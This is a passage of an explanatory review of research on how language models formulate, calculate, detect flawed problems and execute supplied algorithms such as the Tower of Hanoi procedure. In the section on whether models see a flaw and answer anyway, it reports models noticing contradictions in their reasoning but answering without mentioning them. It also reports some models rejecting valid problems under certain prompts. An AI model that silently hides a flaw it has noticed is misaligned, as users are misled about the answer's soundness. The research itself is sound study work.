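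The models in the main comparison answered without any written working, which makes it hard to calculate an expression with several steps. When Cheng and colleagues let four of the models write out their working, accuracy at calculating rose by an average of 58.7 points. Accuracy at writing expressions rose by 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 points with letters. The models in ContextMATH could all write out their working, which mostly removed this obstacle.

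The order may even reverse within the earlier study. When Llama 3 8B showed its working, its calculation score rose by 64.8 points, and so to at least 64.8 percent. It wrote the correct expression with letters only 56.7 percent of the time. Letters may be harder for it than numbers, but calculation was no longer its main weakness.

"Formulation" also covers more of the work in some problems than in others. In a school problem, the right expression contains the whole strategy and leaves only arithmetic, whereas in the cubes problem, a solver with the right formulation still has to find a method for a difficult counting problem. Solving the formulated problem is therefore much harder in ContextMATH than in school problems, although Cao and colleagues still find that formulation is the main source of the added errors.

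The remaining difference is in the stories themselves. School problems usually state their quantities directly and in order, while ContextMATH disguises contest problems as stories about drones or energy systems. The number of steps matters too. On a second set of school problems, which need only one operation, even the small models often calculated better than they formulated, so the larger obstacle shifted from calculation to formulation for the same models.

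Cheng and colleagues also found direct evidence that the two stages can be separate inside a model. They used activation patching, copying hidden states from a subtraction problem with letters into an addition problem with numbers, such as 5 + 3. When they copied the state from one of the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 2, the result of 5 − 3. Because the first problem contained no numbers, the patch must have carried the operation rather than the answer, and later layers applied that operation to the new numbers.

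This worked in several models on one-operation problems, and in two Qwen 2.5 models on two-operation problems. Llama 3 8B solved only 16.5 percent of the two-operation problems without writing out its steps, too few for a useful test. It is unclear whether anything as orderly happens when a model spends thousands of words on an olympiad-style problem and revises its formulation along the way.

### What happens when researchers supply the formulation?

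A more direct test is to give models the mathematical formulation and measure how much they improve. *FrontierOR* (2026) does this for large planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling machines. A model reads a description in ordinary language and writes a program to find a good plan. The benchmark compares the result with that of Gurobi, a commercial program for such problems.

For 50 of the tasks, the researchers also gave five strong models the complete mathematical formulation. Each cell below shows the result without the formulation, then with it. The last column counts plans that were within 1 percent of Gurobi's quality and took no longer to find.

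| Model | Plan meets all constraints | Plan is also within 1% of Gurobi's | Plan is also found at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62% → 68% | 50% → 60% | 34% → 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% → 49% | 38% → 35% | 26% → 22% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 42% → 31% | 37% → 29% | 28% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% → 45% | 39% → 44% | 29% → 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% → 40% | 35% → 35% | 26% → 23% |
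| Average | 49% → 46% | 40% → 41% | 29% → 28% |

On average, the formulation made almost no difference. Claude Fable 5 improved on every measure, while GPT-5.3-Codex got worse on all of them. For most of these models, the main obstacle seems to be designing an efficient algorithm and programming it correctly.

The changes for individual models are less certain. Each model wrote one program per task, and the score changes by 2 points if a single program passes all of its test cases instead of none, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

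The models also had less to formulate from these descriptions than from the stories in ContextMATH. Experts checked that each description mentioned every element of the formulation, and the descriptions stated the constraints in plain words, for example that a machine may serve only one product in each period. The benefit might be larger for a vaguer request from a real company. The models received the formulation in addition to the description, so they had more to read and reconcile.

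The results are a further reason not to rely on error labels, which describe what is wrong with a program but not necessarily what the model needed to write a better one. Across the whole benchmark, wrong or missing constraints were the most common type of error for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39 percent, yet the model did slightly worse when given a formulation that listed the correct constraints. Claude Fable 5 most often made programming errors, but it gained the most from the formulation.

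### Can rewording a problem be enough?

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of help by rewriting problems in mathematics, logic and programming without adding facts or changing the correct answer. A rewrite could list the subgoals, remove the story and bring out the structure, or present the task as a different type of problem. Listing subgoals is close to giving a strategy hint, which researchers also use on problems that are already clearly stated.

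One programming task was to write code that adds a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list. GPT-4o-mini's code changed the existing list and failed the test. When the task was rewritten to ask what the list should look like afterwards, the model's code returned a new list and passed.

Eight models solved an average of 56.0 percent of the original problems. The average rises to 83.6 percent if a problem counts as solved when the model succeeds with the original or any of the rewrites. This 27.6-point gain greatly overstates what rewording can do in practice, because it depends on choosing the best version of each problem after seeing which answers were right.

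Each problem had at least six versions, including the original. Someone guessing at random among four options would be right 25 percent of the time, but would get at least one of six versions right 82 percent of the time. The models weren't guessing at random, but any change of wording can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck.

To see how much extra attempts contribute, Zhang and colleagues ran matched controls on GPT-4o-mini:

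| What the model received | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, three times | 50.3% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of the structured rewrites | 76.0% |
| The original and all available structured rewrites | 80.7% |

For this model, the full gain from structured rewrites was 37.0 points. Six attempts at the original gave a gain of 11.1 points and ordinary paraphrases gave 16.6, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. But structured rewrites differ from one another more than paraphrases do, so they probably lead to more varied answers. That raises the chance that one is right even if none of the rewrites makes the problem clearer. The controls also cover only one fairly weak model.

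The results for listing subgoals avoid this problem because each question had only one such rewrite to choose from. Average accuracy rose from 56.0 to 60.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2.7.

In practice, the version of a problem has to be chosen before anyone knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore used one set of problems to learn which rewrite suits which type of question, and tested the resulting rule on 1,064 new problems. Applying the rule meant rewriting 18.7 percent of them, which raised accuracy by 11.0 points on those problems but only about 2 points overall. When GPT-4o chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it rewrote fell by 5.6 points.

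The rule was useful partly because it turned only 1.3 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 13.0 percent for choices made without it. Randomly chosen rewrites that passed the same quality check gained only 0.8 points, so the check alone does not explain the rule's success.

However, the exact loss from blind rewriting is doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B reportedly lost 1.0 point on the one-fifth of problems that changed, but 6.7 points over the whole set. If the other problems stayed the same, the overall loss should have been about 0.2 points. The figures for the rule are consistent in this respect.

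The rule's benefit also depended heavily on the model. On the problems the rule rewrote, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points and GPT-5-mini gained 2.0. Many of the smaller model's failures on these problems were therefore sensitive to wording, while stating the same task more clearly helped the stronger model much less.

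## Do models notice when a question cannot be answered as asked?

Clearer wording doesn't help when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need for a living room 6 metres long. The answer also depends on the room's width, which they haven't given. A model that notices this has almost nothing left to solve, because it only has to ask for the width.

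Contradictory premises are a less direct test, because the flaw may appear only after some calculation. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. He is $200 short, but seeing this requires doing the sums. Researchers therefore also need to know whether the model can solve a sound version of the problem. For both kinds of flaw, sound versions also show whether a model calls every question flawed, much as the paired car wash questions show whether it always recommends driving.

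### Reasoning models in early 2025

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school problems and checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable. They altered 58 competition problems in a similar way. They also swapped the questions of 300 very simple stories, so that a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils, and generated 50 formulas with undefined variables. They counted a reply as flagging the flaw only if it identified the missing premise and then declined to answer or asked for more information.

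These are some of the results for the school problems:

| Model | Flagged the missing number | Tokens per reply, number missing | Tokens per reply, original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 10.1% | 4,780 | 1,896 |

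Most reasoning models wrote far more than the ordinary models but flagged far fewer unanswerable problems, although o1 flagged more than any other model. None of the 12 models flagged more than 1.4 percent of the original school problems, so they were not just being cautious in general. On the competition problems, Gemma 2 27B, an ordinary model, flagged the most, at 38.5 percent, but it also flagged 11.5 percent of the originals.

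This finding applies to the models of that time, and even then it depended on the type of flaw. Ma and colleagues tested more than 1,000 flawed problems and found that reasoning models did better. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.82 out of 1 for identifying the flaws, while GPT-4o scored 0.61. Only about an eighth of these problems lacked information. Most contained a contradiction or a false assumption, which longer reasoning may well help to uncover. Ma and colleagues could also give full credit to a reply that explained the flaw and then answered a corrected problem, whereas Fan and colleagues would have counted that reply as a failure.

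Inability to solve the problems explains little of the gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. When Ma and colleagues counted only problems that a model could reliably solve in their sound version, GPT-4o's score rose by less than two points and DeepSeek R1's by one.

### What happens when the prompt warns of a flaw?

A warning that a question may be flawed is a mild hint, since the model still has to find the flaw. Several studies compared models with and without such help, but Fan and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

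Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, told models to check for errors in the premises of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems, called PCBench. In half of these problems, the error was in a partial or complete solution supplied with the question. Huang and colleagues removed a premise or the question itself from competition problems and told models they could ask for information if they needed it. Ma and colleagues added an instruction such as "Please solve these problems with criticism." Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *DNR Bench*, gave models 50 unanswerable questions, with instructions that included abstaining where necessary.

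| Study and model | Flaws caught without the help | Flaws caught with it | Effect on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBench, o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | Not tested |
| PCBench, DeepSeek R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | 18.7% | 44.0% | Needless questions rose from 3.4% to 3.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% | 50.3% | Needless questions rose from 2.3% to 7.9% |
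| Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 66.9% | Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% |
| Bamgbose and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% | 82% | Not tested |
| Bamgbose and colleagues, o3-mini | 0% | 2% | Not tested |

The rows from Huang and colleagues cover missing premises in the harder of their two sets of problems. They are the best evidence here that a warning improves recognition, because they include rates for both flawed and sound problems. With the warning, the gap between the rates of justified and needless questions grew from 15 to 40 points for DeepSeek R1 and from 21 to 42 for Claude. Even with explicit permission to ask, both models missed about half of the incomplete problems.

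The jump for o4-mini is much larger but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues gave models the original, error-free problems only without the instruction. With it, o4-mini might have reported errors in those problems too.

The near-zero result for o3-mini is probably weak evidence about recognition. Bamgbose and colleagues scored replies under a 1,000-token limit, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it answers. On PCBench, the instruction raised o3-mini's rate from 14 to 73 percent. The instructions in DNR Bench also did harm, lowering GPT-4o's score from 84 to 8 percent on 25 prompts that tested whether models answer only what the prompt asks.

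A warning can also change how models fail. *PremiseSQL* (2026) reports that stronger instructions made models less likely to silently fill in a missing premise when given database queries with flawed premises. A larger share of the remaining failures came from models reading too much into limited evidence about the database.

### Missing facts and false ones

Even when warned, models recognise some types of flaw far more often than others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four fairly old models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 389 unanswerable questions adapted from school problems. The models recognised missing information 92 to 95 percent of the time and recognised fabricated evidence 78 to 90 percent of the time. When a question asked for a value that nobody can know yet, they recognised the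 problem in 36 to 74 percent of cases. Three of the four models recognised impossible premises in only 7 to 8 percent of cases.

The prompt told the models not to invent an answer if the question had a false premise, an impossible scenario or missing information, so the low rates can't be due to a lack of permission to object. The fourth model, the small phi4-mini, reached 47 percent on impossible premises, although it was the weakest at solving the original problems. It may have declined more often in general. Golsefid used a different prompt for the sound problems, so there is no false-alarm rate to check this.

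Models may overlook a false premise because, unlike a missing number, it doesn't stop the calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the total in dollars for 14 items without a price. The model replied that it couldn't determine the total when the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", but answered $42 without comment when the question began with a made-up price of $3 each. That answer is arguably reasonable, because "given that" introduces something the reader is meant to accept. In other cases, though, models wrongly attributed the invented premise to the passage they were reading.

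Some models don't recognise a false premise even when asked about it directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. When asked whether the questions were sound, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to the sound ones and 0.84 to those with a false premise. It may not have known the relevant facts, in which case a warning could hardly have helped.

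### Do the newest models still miss flaws?

The strongest models of autumn 2026 catch nearly every flaw in the available engineering tests without being warned that a problem may be flawed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports results for 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is flawed; for example, it might state a load that the beam cannot carry. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3.

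Most models rarely rejected a sound problem. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was hard to do by hand, so its rejections of the flawed problems are not evidence that it noticed the flaws.

The researchers later replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws, but the new label hinted that there might be some:

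| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Sound problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 1 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 2 |

The models still rarely rejected sound problems, so the new format did not just make them reject more of everything. However, three of the four models solved fewer sound problems. The size of Opus 5's gain is also uncertain, because its results had varied between three earlier runs with the original format, in which it rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems.

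Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, made the test more precise by setting beam loads and disk speeds at known distances from the point of failure. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 sound ones. Some of the impossible designs were only 0.01 percent over the limit.

Opus 5 did much worse on the beams. It rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it could calculate the beams' limits very accurately when asked separately. Part of the problem was an unstated assumption about the beam's middle support, so Yang and Wang wrote new designs that stated it. Opus 5 still accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full answer, even though the prompt said when to decline. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was achievable, it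 rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms on 40 sound designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash also rejected all 20 impossible beams it received, including the six it had accepted in full answers. Both models could therefore judge whether a design was possible, even though they accepted impossible ones when giving full answers.

### Do models see the flaw and answer anyway?

A warning might make a model look for flaws, or it might make the model report flaws it would have noticed anyway. If the second explanation is right, then in many apparent recognition failures the model notices the flaw but answers anyway, a habit that training may have created by rewarding answers. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "know-act gap" for the difference between detecting a flaw when prompted and acting on it unprompted.

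Models' written reasoning gives this explanation some support. In the study by Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable in 95.5 percent of its attempts at the altered school problems, on average by its second paragraph, but it flagged only 16.5 percent of them in its answers. In a PCBench problem, one premise implies that Mariah used 91 yards of yarn and another gives 182. DeepSeek R1 wrote "So that contradicts" in its reasoning, then chose 182 and did not mention the conflict in its answer.

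But a passing doubt doesn't show that a model has recognized the problem. Reasoning models often question themselves and move on, and DeepSeek R1 wrote "wait" 3.5 times per reply even on the sound school problems. Huang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting only reasoning in which the model identified a need to ask for information. Among failures on problems with a missing premise, only 19 to 28 percent met it. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model did try to deal with the gap, for example by assuming a value, but a model can do that without treating the gap as a reason to stop. When the question itself was missing, models identified the need to ask in at most 5 percent of failures and usually invented a goal instead.

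Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted models partway through unanswerable problems and asked for an immediate answer. Where the original attempt had repeated itself until it reached the length limit, the models correctly answered "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the cases. This suggests they had some grounds for stopping earlier. However, the original prompt already allowed that answer, and repeated interruptions gave the models several chances to produce it. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

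The evidence that training affects flagging is stronger. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. Qwen's rate of flagging missing numbers in school problems fell from 34 to 5 percent, while its accuracy on sound problems fell from 92 to 91 percent. So few examples are unlikely to have removed the model's ability to notice missing numbers, and more likely taught it to keep going.

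*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that models almost never declined unanswerable questions after ordinary reinforcement training, which rewards correct answers. When unanswerable problems made up 10 percent of the training material, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on one benchmark was 81 percent instead of 1 percent, usually with only a modest loss of accuracy on answerable questions. The rewards clearly affected how often the model refused, but this training may have taught it to look for missing information as well as to report it.

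Newer models often show in their replies that they have seen the flaw. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 were together counted as missing 12 of 90 flawed mechanics problems in their first runs, but all 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then solved a corrected problem. Software that reads only the word "solved" would miss the flaw, though a person reading the reply would learn of it. Whether such a reply is a failure depends on what the user needs. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes silently inventing a premise from openly assuming one, and ranks a conditional answer or a request for the missing fact above a plain refusal.

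Yang and Wang also changed the incentive by telling models that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and declining scored zero. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disk problems, up from 5, with no false alarms. This fits the idea that models answer because answering is usually rewarded, although the prompt also drew attention to the option of declining. But the same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 valid beam problems.

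Other failures don't fit this explanation. Sonnet 5 made the relevant check in 14 of the 30 flawed mechanics problems but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, a gauge reading contradicted the rest of the problem, and Sonnet 5 took it as confirmation of its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly showed no sign of checking.

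## Do models fail even when given the exact procedure?

A complete procedure is about the strongest hint researchers can give without stating the answer. A model that has one doesn't need to identify the type of problem or find a strategy. If it still fails, it probably made a mistake in carrying out the procedure, provided that it tried to follow the steps and had enough room to write the answer.

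In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models the procedure for solving a famous puzzle and found that it hardly helped. The paper started a long argument about whether the models had failed to reason, made small slips or run out of output space.

### Four puzzles

The researchers used puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time:

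| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
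| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure. Accuracy fell to about zero on all four puzzles once they were large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

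The number of moves doesn't fully explain where models fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions of that size in training.

### Supplying the algorithm

To move n disks, one can move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The same method works for the n − 1 disks, and so on down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

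M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Shojaee and colleagues added this method to the prompt as pseudocode, a program written partly in plain words. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

The recognition rate, which is the success rate without the hint divided by the rate with it, is therefore close to 1. This suggests that the models were not failing for lack of a method. They had probably learned the method in training, since it is a standard programming exercise. The estimate is only informative for puzzle sizes that models sometimes solve, since both success rates are zero on larger puzzles.

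The pseudocode is recursive, so a model following it still has to keep track of its place in the nested calls as well as the positions of the disks. A rule that gives each move directly would be a stronger hint.

Critics suggested that the algorithm made no difference only because the Tower of Hanoi is so familiar. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping and again found no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode for that puzzle tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the result is much weaker evidence about how well models execute a known procedure.

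### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting m moves right in a row is pᵐ. Ten disks require 1,023 moves, so with p = 0.999 the chance of getting them all right is about 36 percent.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right | If 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
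| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes a mistake once in a hundred moves would therefore do fairly well at five disks and almost always fail at eight. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the original paper should have compared its results with this kind of baseline. Their argument applies directly to the test in which models were given the algorithm, because knowing the method does not prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

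However, the error rate per move seems to rise as the puzzle grows, rather than staying constant. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of the attempts had gone wrong by move 50 at a constant rate, only about 65 percent would get through the 31 moves for five disks, but Claude was almost perfect at that size.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation. At each point in a text, a language model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, and it does this slightly imprecisely. They suggest that these small errors accumulate with length until a wrong token beats the right one. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly err, q. When q is 2, it reduces to

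accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The formula can produce nearly perfect accuracy on short tasks followed by a steep fall on longer ones. With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. A constant error rate with the same accuracy at 100 would give about 80 percent at 50 and 40 percent at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using ten disks and a more direct rule than the pseudocode. Under this rule, the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number determines which disk moves. Move 6 is 110, whose last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. They also labelled the disks in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and the formula fitted the decline well.

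A good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove the proposed mechanism is right, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the experiment shows that the collapse also occurs outside the nested pseudocode.

Shojaee and colleagues doubt that chance slips are the main cause. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek R1's choice of tokens, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. But a model without randomness can still make mistakes, and because it gives essentially one answer per puzzle, this test can't measure how often it would slip.

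### Did the models run out of space?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply that lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author, argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits at the sizes where the models failed. A revised version says only that the solutions risk exceeding those limits. Khan and colleagues estimate that each move takes about 8 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would take about 65,500 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000.

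By the same estimate, the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,000 tokens. The prompt required models to write out the full list of moves for every solution they considered, but the limit left room for about 30 such lists. The models also made wrong moves long before they could have reached the limit. The limit explains failures at 13 disks or more, and perhaps some at slightly smaller sizes, but not the collapse at eight, which happened both with and without the algorithm.

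A model might still skip steps because it expects the answer to be too long. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They tested only one model, with ten attempts per size, but the length of the answer alone doesn't easily explain the result.

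On other tasks, output limits can account for most of the failures. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded whether each answer was complete before grading it. They gave five models 150 competition mathematics problems and allowed 2,048 tokens per answer:

| Models | Attempts | Not marked correct | Cut off without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 450 | 77 | 49 |
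| Two DeepSeek models | 300 | 75 | 5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the Qwen models' failures were unfinished answers. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, those models finished all five of their previously unfinished answers. Three were marked correct and two wrong, so an unfinished answer might have turned out either way. The models had extended reasoning switched off, and with it on they would probably have hit the original limit more often.

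Many completed answers marked wrong weren't wrong either. Yang and Hou had three other models check 164 answers that the automatic grader had rejected, including some written under the higher limit. All three models accepted 118 of them. It is worth checking that an answer is complete and actually wrong before calling it a failure of recognition or capability.

### Impossible puzzles and the use of code

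Some of the River Crossing puzzles in the first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* have no solution. When the boat holds three people, at most five pairs can cross, but Shojaee and colleagues also tested larger groups and counted every failure against the models.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A large puzzle solved by repeating one pattern of crossings can be easier than a small one with few valid routes. The objection that some of the original puzzles were unsolvable invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but it doesn't explain why the original models already failed with three. It also doesn't affect the supplied-algorithm result, because nobody supplied an algorithm for River Crossing.

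Another objection is that models can solve the puzzles if they are allowed to write code. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, note that Opus and Lawsen got the same models to write a program that produces the complete Tower of Hanoi solution. This is good evidence that the models have the algorithm, so it supports the view that they fail at execution. It doesn't contradict the supplied-algorithm result, because a computer running the program makes the moves instead of the model. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves, though the program is enough for someone who just needs the puzzle solved.

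Code only helps if the strategy is right. Khan and colleagues describe conversations in which two models with access to code tried to take 20 pairs across a river in a boat for four. GPT-4o ran a program based on a faulty plan and accepted the invalid result. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it discovered the fault by simulating the crossings and then found a plan that worked. Without code, o4-mini had failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some attempts it declared solvable puzzles of this kind "logically impossible". These are individual conversations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

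Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper in response to critics. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and added the Checker Jumping algorithm and the test without randomness. The version published at NeurIPS also compares another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. It still concludes that models "fail to use explicit algorithms". The results support the narrower claim that the algorithm didn't help these models with the Tower of Hanoi. The models may well have been using it already and making mistakes.

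### How long can models follow a plan?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution with a task that needs no strategy or outside knowledge. Models were given a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "house" is −30, the total after those two words is −18.

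Nearly all the models tested got the first word right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had kept the total right in fewer than half of its attempts. It received one word per turn and answered without writing out its working.

If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

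where p is again the chance of getting one step right. For a 50 percent chance of success, H is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Reducing errors from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would look like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the model reliable for ten times as long.

Reasoning before answering made a very large difference. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written working, even the very large DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. These are the results for four reasoning models, with the constant error rate that each would imply:

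| Model | Words in one turn | Equivalent error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates are only a rough guide, since a model can check its work or add the numbers in groups. The limits also may not apply to Tower of Hanoi, because each move there depends on the previous ones, whereas the order of the words doesn't matter in this task.

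The study also found that models without extended reasoning make more errors when the conversation contains their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Larger models handled long histories better, but not the errors in them. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the conversation reduced it.

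Qwen3 models with extended reasoning were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This finding only covers answers from previous turns, so a reasoning model could still be misled by a mistake within a single long stretch of reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, that is where it would make most of its mistakes.

### Which steps go wrong?

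Pushkin and Abbé supplied the best strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Their Checker Jumping prompt gives a simple rule for choosing each move, so the model doesn't have to search. In one set of tests, they asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh conversation containing only the rules, the strategy and the current position, so the model had no long history to confuse it.

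On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8 percent of the time. When it failed, it had usually chosen the wrong move despite having the strategy. When it failed on Checker Jumping, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the resulting board incorrectly, often leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. Most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few large boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed at certain steps more than half of the time.

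Asking several times and taking the most common answer doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé therefore developed a method, LEAD, that asks for the next eight moves whenever the answers for a single move disagree. It combines predictions made from the current position and the one before it, so the model can often get past a step that it would fail in isolation. These are some of the success rates on Checker Jumping:

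| Model and checkers of each colour | Moves | One move at a time | With voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

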